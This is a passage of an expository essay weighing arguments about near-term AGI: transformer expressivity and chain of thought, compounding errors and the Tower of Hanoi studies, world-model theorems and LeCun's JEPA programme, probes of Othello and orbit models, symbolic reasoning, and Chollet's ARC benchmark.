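Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with image classification. The proof uses nothing specific to people, so it would also show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks were doing so by 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a puzzle hard because it belongs to a family that includes hard ones.

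Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner with a bias suited to that structure might succeed where a learner without that bias would fail. The same reasoning applies to the no-free-lunch theorems. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images.

Guerzhoy also considers a way of repairing the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages, so some human behaviour is unpredictable to anyone without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so failing to predict it isn't a shortcoming in a would-be AGI. If the examples include the intermediate steps written on the paper, learning may become much easier. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

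Because the theorem sets a low bar, its application to people is also easy to check. When an LLM continues a passage written by a person, it picks the person's next word far more often than a random choice from its vocabulary would. Yet van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard. They could reply that text is only part of human behaviour, and that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But the theorem doesn't specify how complex situations must be before learning fails, and the first AGI will have to handle only situations that people can handle.

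Like Church's theorem, general results about how hard it is to find mathematical proofs don't stop computers from solving particular problems. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives the example of the Robbins problem in algebra, which an automated theorem prover solved in 1996.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists have firmer results about transformers, because they can define the design precisely. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why theorists usually compare transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates joined by wires, with signals moving only forwards. Some gates compute "and", "or" and "not". A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, which is the number of steps that must happen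 in sequence.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A transformer also has a fixed depth: a model with 100 layers uses all 100 whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. Its attention gathers information from many positions at once, much as a majority gate does. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that whatever a transformer computes in a single pass lies within TC0, assuming the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough precision to count positions.

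TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting. Most theorists think it excludes problems in which each step depends on the one before. For example, if someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then reads out a long list of swaps, working out where the ball ends up is probably outside TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives other examples, including whether one can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets. These exclusions depend on conjectures, because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

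The limit also holds only when inputs can be arbitrarily long. In the cup problem, a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps, because 2^20 is just over a million. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve both the cup problem and the street problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. So a deep enough model could in principle handle every list of swaps that fits into its context, although no fixed number of layers would be enough for lists of every length.

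### What chain of thought adds

A transformer that writes intermediate steps can read them back, so it is not limited to one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how its computational power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of n tokens.

| Tokens of working | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little more, and still not the street problem |
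| About n | The cup problem, and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| About n² | The street problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

With the cups, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so that finding each new position takes only one easy step. The general proof uses the same idea. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a transformer can imitate it by writing one token for each of its steps. The transformer works out what is on a part of the tape by using attention to find the last time the machine wrote there. In the other direction, simulating a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n takes roughly t² + n² operations, apart from smaller factors, because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. If t is a power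 of n, the total is polynomial in n.

The construction needs a slightly modified transformer, an idealized form of attention, and room for a long chain of thought. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect that long chains would often be impractical. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the theory allows inputs of any length, while real models have a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. A harness can partly get around these limits by storing notes in files, much as people use paper for calculations too long to do in their heads.

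An architectural argument therefore can't rest only on the fixed number of layers. There is no good evidence that people can solve large instances of problems that can't be solved in polynomial time, so a transformer with enough room to write out intermediate steps has no known disadvantage compared with people in what it could compute. It may still fail to learn those computations.

### Expressible is not the same as learned

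Merrill and Sabharwal's result about chain of thought shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them from any realistic set of data. Landgrebe and Smith make the same point about an older theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They are right that the theorem doesn't establish that a network can learn to be intelligent.

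The distinction also weakens arguments that infer a limit of the architecture from a model's mistakes. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, reports in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) that Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer to 452352 + 547647 (the correct answer is 999,999). Addition is well within TC0, so the theorem can't explain this mistake. Allen-Zhu attributes such errors to too little training on similar sums. He also thinks that failures in complex reasoning usually come from the training data, which often contain too few hard problems and too few intermediate ones that lead up to them.

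He found that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, failed a very basic task. The models read three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the second group's birth years, the models did no better than guessing. Larger models with more training can do this, so the small models' failure is weak evidence about the design.

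Design does affect what a model learns in practice, though. Allen-Zhu added small components, called Canon layers, that let each token's representation mix directly with those of its neighbours. In artificial tasks, this at least doubled the number of links a small transformer could follow without writing anything down. If a model can follow four links internally and writes eight steps, it can follow 32, so a modest change to the network can greatly reduce the number of steps it has to write. These were controlled experiments with small models, and frontier models may gain less. But they suggest that a weakness can come from the architecture and still be easy to fix, and anyone arguing that general AI is far off has to rule out that possibility.

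### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun, whose wider case is that AI needs a world model, has also argued that writing one token at a time is a flaw in itself. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is right is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error on each token, is 0.01, the model has about a 37% chance of getting all of 100 tokens right. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that this kind of model cannot produce long answers reliably.

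The calculation is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, carry almost no risk. There are usually many good ways to continue a text, and a model can correct earlier mistakes in its chain of thought. If it corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens rises from 0.004% to about 90%. But correction at a fixed rate only postpones the problem, and at 100,000 tokens the success rate falls to about 0.005%.

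In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that an exponential decline in success with task length fitted METR's results on software tasks fairly well, when length was measured by the time a person would need rather than the number of tokens. On this pattern, an agent that completes half of all 14-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting four and a half hours, but 99% only of those lasting about 12 minutes. LeCun was therefore right to worry about reliability. But METR's time horizons have risen steeply while the models still generated one token at a time, so the error rate is not a fixed property of that method.

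### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known evidence of a collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

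On easy versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude did well with small stacks but scored close to zero at ten disks. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, despite having plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm hardly improved their results.

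*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author, soon pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. Apple's researchers had counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. The reply also argued that models had run out of room to write their answers, or had stopped because the list of moves was so long. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they could write one. He later said he had intended the paper as a joke and that it contained errors, but the larger river puzzles really were impossible.

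Limits on output length don't explain all of the Tower of Hanoi results. Apple's researchers allowed 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the 1,023 moves for ten disks take only about 10,000 tokens, although the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would not fit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by a Spanish group, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing tests. Models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could give the solution in stages, but they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the group used only solvable versions.

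Compounding errors could account for much of the collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate makes the success rate drop suddenly. A model that makes a mistake on one move in about 370 would complete eight disks (255 moves) half the time, nine disks 25% of the time and ten disks only 6% of the time, with the same understanding of the puzzle throughout. Compounding errors don't explain why models wrote out less reasoning on harder versions, which may have been a habit they picked up in training. But the results are poor evidence that the models couldn't reason, since most people would also make a slip while writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks.

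In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they gave each move to a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the rules, a strategy and the current position, but not the earlier moves. The software asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. It discarded answers that were too long or incorrectly formatted, because those were more likely to be wrong.

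If errors are independent and the required lead is k votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is at most

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ).

If e is 0.01 and there is no voting, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly is about 1 in 10^4577. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99% and takes roughly four times as much computation as no voting. Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead, because the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers needed a lead of only three because their model made mistakes on well under 1% of moves.

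So a system built from error-prone LLM calls can carry out a very long task without a mistake. But the Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well, because the researchers already knew how to divide the task into tiny steps and gave the model the strategy. In most long projects, part of the work is deciding what the steps should be. Voting also helps only if the model finds the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it usually misreads a contract in the same way, asking it again will mostly add votes for the mistake.

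## Does general intelligence require a world model or explicit symbols?

Yann LeCun's main objection to LLMs is that an intelligent system needs a world model, which lets it predict the effects of its actions, and he thinks LLMs don't have one. This objection is separate from the proofs about computation, none of which rules out a general AI built around an LLM.

The idea that thinking depends on such a model is older than AI. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that after learning a maze, rats could take shortcuts they had never walked. Others doubted that machines need anything similar. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at it and react.

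### A theorem about agents with long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that Brooks's approach has a limit, because an agent that is reasonably good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings. An outsider could reconstruct that model from the agent's actions alone.

The proof concerns a simplified world with finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is either a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the workshop and then switching on the lathe, or a choice between several such series. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

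Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Someone gives it a choice of goals: press the left button and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or press the right button and have it open more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the right button. If the threshold is 80, it presses the left one. By changing the threshold and noting where the robot switches, an observer can work out that the door opens about 70% of the time. The same method works for every action in every state, and the error is at most

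|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate. For the door, with δ at 10%, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points if the robot can handle 101 sub-goals, and within 0.7 points if it can handle 10,001. Even a robot that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives away the answer to within about two points at 10,001 sub-goals. So an agent with long goals needs an accurate model even if it often fails. An agent that only ever pursues the next step doesn't need one, and Richens and colleagues prove that too.

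Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the goals got longer.

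The proof's choice of goals is a more serious weakness. Hardly anyone wants a door to open at most 60 times in 100, and an agent could be excellent at ordinary work but still very bad at such bets. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but their proof uses these bets.

The theorem is still good support for the claim that AGI requires a world model, in a weak sense of the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for simulators, video generators and even ordinary rules for choosing actions. In the theorem, it means only that the agent's choices contain the information. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would qualify. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

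The theorem also doesn't count against LLMs, because it applies to every design. If an LLM agent reliably achieves long and varied goals in some environment, it has a model of that environment, whatever its designers intended. The theorem doesn't show whether more training would help an agent that fails to achieve them. The strongest models now complete many software tasks that take people hours, which suggests that they have a fair model of how software behaves, though their model of a physical task such as loading a dishwasher might still be very poor.

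### LeCun's case against LLMs

LeCun argues that LLMs lack a world model. In an interview reported by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, he named two defects that he thinks no patch can repair. He said LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions, because they are reproducing patterns in text when they describe what might happen. They also can't plan by searching through possible actions. In his view, a chain of thought compares which plan sounds better rather than what would happen if someone carried the plans out.

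His example is a question about whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many LLMs have recommended walking because it is close, although the car has to get there too. The mistake is revealing, but it is weak evidence that these systems have no model of the physical world. People also miss the obvious point in trick questions, and a system with a patchy world model would make the same error as a system with none.

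The objection about planning is stronger, though it applies less to software than to the physical world. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so it often doesn't need to predict the result. This trial and error is close to what Brooks recommended, but it works badly when a mistake is harmful or permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or a robot drops a glass.

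LeCun also argues that token prediction won't extend to the physical world. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video. The Decoder reports that he made this point in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, and added that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed for 20 years. "Failed" is too strong, because a paper LeCun co-wrote, described below, mentions systems that generate future images of games such as Minecraft well enough to help agents learn with less practice.

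### A child's eyes and the internet's text

The best-known part of LeCun's case is a calculation, which he repeated in an interview that the Chinese news site ifeng covered in November 2026. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text that is publicly available online. At three bytes a token, that is

20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

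16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun estimates that a small child has already taken in as much data through sight as the largest LLM gets from text, about 100 terabytes each. He concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI.

The multiplication is right, but the conclusion follows only if bytes measure useful information, and they don't. A camera facing a blank wall for 16,000 hours would also record 115 terabytes at that rate. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, which is why ordinary video compression can shrink a film a hundredfold or more with little visible loss. Text is much less repetitive, and people wrote most of it because they thought something was worth saying. Children blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes, yet they can grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

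An LLM and a four-year-old have taken in about the same number of bytes, so even if bytes were a fair measure, we would expect them to know about the same amount. The byte counts wouldn't explain why the LLM knows less about cups and more about contract law. LeCun's argument also needs the claim that text leaves out something important about the physical world. That is plausible, but companies can also train an LLM on video, sound and action.

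Adding video doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model built with LeCun's approach, on more than a million hours of video, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). That is about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, but the model falls far short of a four-year-old's abilities. Comparing the number of bytes leaves out that a child chooses where to look and finds out what happens when she pushes things, and that she may have a better learning method.

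### What LeCun would build

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If someone pushes an open bottle full of water, anybody can predict that it may fall over, but not which way or how each drop will catch the light. A JEPA therefore doesn't try to predict the picture. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a short list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes that list and an action and predicts the list for the next image. In symbols, training reduces

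‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²,

where zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's list for the next image and ẑₜ₊₁ is the prediction. Details that nobody could predict only add to the error, so the encoder has a reason to drop them.

If this were the only rule, the encoder could make every prediction right by giving the same list for every image, but the lists would then be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier JEPAs needed complicated remedies for it. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026), which LeCun co-authored, prevents it with one extra training term, which penalizes the encoder unless its lists follow a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours.

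To act, the system encodes its current view and a picture of the goal. It tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first few actions and plans again. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than a rival that relies on a large pretrained vision model. It beat that rival at pushing a T-shaped block into place, but was slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm and did worse in the simplest test, moving between two rooms. Its measured surprise was higher when an object jumped to a new place than during normal events, while a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect. Maes and colleagues say it can plan only over short horizons.

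Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) address that limit in *H-JEPA*. Several of them, including LeCun, work at LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs. Their method stacks JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below, and the top level's predictions become targets for the next level down. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze, the upper levels kept track of the robot's location and lost the details of its leg positions. Three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, but adding a fourth lowered it to 63%. Three levels did poorly in the block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. The method also improved planning on recorded video from real robots, but no robot acted on the plans in that test.

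After training on about 62 hours of robot data, V-JEPA 2 controlled real robots in laboratories it had not trained in, and completed 65 to 80% of tasks that involved picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down. These results are respectable for a young method, and they are much better evidence than the byte count that predicting abstract representations is useful. But the tasks were simple, and nobody has yet shown that the method scales to anything like general intelligence. LeCun's own plan also includes LLMs, to handle language, code and mathematics.

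LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor are both transformers, as nearly all LLMs are. So LeCun mostly disagrees with the mainstream about what the network should learn to predict and how it should choose actions. His programme is closer to the mainstream than "dead end" suggests, since a company could train JEPA-like components on its existing chips and connect them to an LLM.

### Self-driving cars and robots

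On 22 November 2026, after news of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied sarcastically in a post that NDTV (2026) prints in full. He wrote that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk had "billions of hours of training data". He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

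Level 5 means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions. LeCun is right that nobody has built such a car, but driverless cars are much better than his post implies. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

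Waymo's driverless cars still make mistakes that few people would. On 5 November, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California motorway, and the next day another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California then barred Waymo from its motorways, and the company suspended motorway rides in every market, as Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. A system can therefore be safer than people on average but worse in unusual situations, as one would expect if its model of the world were good but incomplete.

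Evidence from robotics supports LeCun better. He says that the usual way of extending LLMs to robots, using models that turn images and instructions into movements, has basically failed. 鉅亨網 cites a 2025 test of seven such models in which changing the lighting or camera angle sharply reduced their success. But robots built on LeCun's own method also fail at a fifth to a third of simple pick-and-place tasks, so the failures may be due as much to the difficulty of the problem as to LLMs.

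The implications for AGI are less clear. As one of LeCun's readers pointed out, his comparison with teenagers leaves out the 17 years they spent learning about the world before their first lesson. And if AGI means an AI that can do the full range of *cognitive* work, it could exist while robots are still clumsy. LeCun would probably answer that cognitive work also depends on physical understanding. In October he told an audience in Seoul that language "turns out to be easy", and that code and mathematics suit LLMs because they are predictable, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). But many jobs consist almost entirely of language, code and mathematics, so if these are easy for AI, it might do most office work before a robot can clear a table.

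### Looking for world models inside networks

Researchers can also look inside a network to see whether it has learned a world model that nobody built into it. The classic experiment uses the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style network trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

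The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is on each square from the main network's internal activity. It was correct more than 98% of the time. When they changed the internal activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves usually changed to fit that board, so the network was using the information. A 2023 follow-up found that an even simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by color. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

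These results refute the claim that predicting the next token can never produce an internal model of what the tokens describe. But Othello has strict rules and a board of only 64 squares, and networks have done worse on harder tests.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next, which it did extremely accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit those predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found were absurd and differed between groups of solar systems. One used the cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. A simple method given the planets' true masses, positions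 and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. A trained network often got squares wrong when reconstructing the board, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had recovered enough of the board for its task. In their results, learning to predict moves also helped with other questions about the board. After some further training, a transformer that had learned to predict moves identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not.

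A network trained only to predict orbits does not need to learn about forces, which explains the orbit result. Kepler predicted the planets' paths very well by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with forces. The result fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which implies that an agent must learn how its world works only when it has varied goals that depend on those workings.

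The failure isn't inherent to transformers either. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of it to the way Vafa's group turned positions into tokens. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting representation, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, and their transformer learned Kepler's ellipses. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian force. These changes are small, but the simulated planets all orbited the same fixed sun, and Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. A company that wants its model to discover unknown laws wouldn't know which changes to make.

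There is less evidence about full-sized LLMs. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, but the test was small and those models are now well over a year old. By contrast, *From Word to World* (2025) reports that LLMs with suitable training can predict how text-based environments respond to long series of actions, and that agents make safer decisions with help from these LLMs. The benefit depended on how well the training covered the situations that came up.

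*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes a middle position that fits this evidence well. It describes the world models of LLM agents as implicit and fragmented, with pieces in the weights, the prompt, stored notes and the harness. This makes the models hard to inspect or correct, which is a good reason to expect the agents to be unreliable. Whether it also prevents them from becoming general depends on how much reliability AGI requires and whether more training fills the gaps in their world models.

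### Rules, variables and the word "jump"

The argument about symbols is older. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A system that stores "John", "loves" and "the girl" as separate symbols, and combines them by rules, has this ability automatically. A neural network could learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks either fail to explain why human thought is systematic or succeed only by building a symbol system out of neurons.

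The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a concrete example of the problem in the late 1990s. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every example is even and so ends in 0. A person who had seen the same examples would copy 1111 correctly, but a standard network of that time answered 1110, because the last digit had been 0 throughout its training. The person has learned a rule with a variable, "whatever x is, say x", while the network has learned a separate response for each digit.

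Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned this into a larger test called SCAN in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions they call for, so "jump twice and run" is paired with JUMP JUMP RUN. When the researchers chose the training commands at random, networks got nearly all the remaining ones right. In another version, a network saw "jump" only by itself, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of combinations, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) puts the average score at 12.5%. A person who learns the made-up adjective "daxy" can use it in any sentence straight away, and Lake and Baroni suggested that networks need so much data partly because they lack this ability.

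*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that the SCAN test didn't always measure the kind of generalization it was meant to, and that networks that did well on it could do badly at translating actions back into commands. The networks were also small and learned English verbs only from SCAN.

Lake and Baroni later supplied the best evidence against the need for explicit symbols. In 2023 they trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each of which gave the words new meanings. To do well, the network had to learn how to combine words it had just been given. On a new language it did about as well as people and made similar mistakes, and it solved the "jump" test almost perfectly. It still failed when the answers were longer than any in its training. The design contained no explicit symbols or rules, which means that much of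 what had been missing in 2017 was the right training.

Current LLMs easily pass the everyday version of this test. Someone can invent a verb, define it once and use it in a complicated instruction, and the model will usually follow it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that such a model must have built a symbol system inside itself. That may be true, but in that case a network can acquire explicit symbols through training, and the argument no longer shows that engineers have to put them in.

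### Does a proof checker make a hybrid?

Marcus concludes from his argument that engineers should combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In a sense they now do, since many LLMs can run code. Mathematicians and AI companies also connect LLMs to Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. In July 2025, Marcus claimed that reasoning models such as o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did much better when they could run code.

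He has a point, because an LLM that does arithmetic by running a line of code gets the exact answer from a symbolic machine, and one that submits a proof to Lean can find out which step is wrong. People who predicted that networks would benefit from such help were right, and predicting text has not made it unnecessary.

Yet the network hardly had to change to use programming languages and proof checkers. These tools existed long before LLMs could use them, and the model calls on them by writing text, as it does everything else. The model also has to work out which instructions are needed and write the program before an interpreter can run it. A correct program of a few hundred lines uses variables, nested rules and definitions that refer to one another, all of which Marcus said networks handle badly.

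Models do not always need the tools, either. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language and no proof checker. Symbolic programs may have helped to train these models by checking solutions, but the models did not use any during the competition.

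It seems fair to call an LLM with a code interpreter a "hybrid", but the call for hybrids is no longer a strong architectural argument against near-term AGI. Either general intelligence doesn't need explicit symbols, and their absence from the network is no obstacle, or it does, and developers can already supply them after a few years of ordinary engineering.

Marcus could reply that this kind of combination is too shallow, because the symbols appear only when the model writes code, and most of its knowledge of the world remains implicit in its weights. For some subjects, the model can make that knowledge explicit. When asked about a planet's orbit, it can write and run a short program based on Newton's law, which gives it an explicit world model that the transformer studied by Vafa and colleagues never learned. LeCun regards such tools as patches that leave the model's own understanding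 unchanged, but the answer about the orbit will be right. No one can write down the laws of a salary negotiation or a crowded kitchen in the same way, and Lean can't check a plan for either, so the system has to rely on whatever it learned in training about people and things.

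## Does general intelligence require fast learning that continues after training?

A system that cannot learn after training will do badly when a job is new or circumstances change. Two proposed requirements follow from this: sample efficiency, which means learning from little data, and retention, which means keeping what one has learned and building on it. A student who grasps a proof in ten minutes but forgets it within days is sample-efficient but retains little. A chess program that stores every game it plays but needs millions of games to improve is not sample-efficient.

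### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects that AI researchers had mostly been measuring skill rather than intelligence. With enough data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system reach any level of skill at a single task. People have to learn chess, so playing it well is evidence that a person can learn other things, but a chess program's skill is not evidence that the program can. According to The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

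This is why his definition of intelligence measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out some refinements, each task adds to a system's score in proportion to

(value of the skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalizing is harder when the test differs a lot from the practice. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, each starting with prior knowledge worth 100 rounds of practice. One needs another 100 rounds and the other needs 10,000. Adding prior knowledge and practice gives denominators of 200 and 10,100, so the faster learner scores about 50 times as high on this task. Chollet leaves out retention because he assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts every task afresh, although he says the measure could be extended to lifelong learning.

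Not everyone accepts that intelligence is a rate of learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines learning efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it spends gaining it. A deployed system that has stopped learning scores zero on this measure, but the paper also counts what the system has already acquired as intelligence. That seems right, since a doctor who learned nothing new this week can still diagnose her patients. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and does not call it the only valid one.

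### A test of learning from three examples

Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. In one puzzle, every input grid has a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and in every output grid the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver gets a new input grid, without instructions, and must draw the whole output grid with every cell correct. Nearly every puzzle has its own rule. The only prior knowledge the puzzles require is what Chollet considers inborn in humans, such as that objects persist and can touch.

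In 2019 he wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the test. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each puzzle. Ordinary LLMs did much worse. GPT-4o, for example, scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% on a limited budget and 87% with far more computation. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

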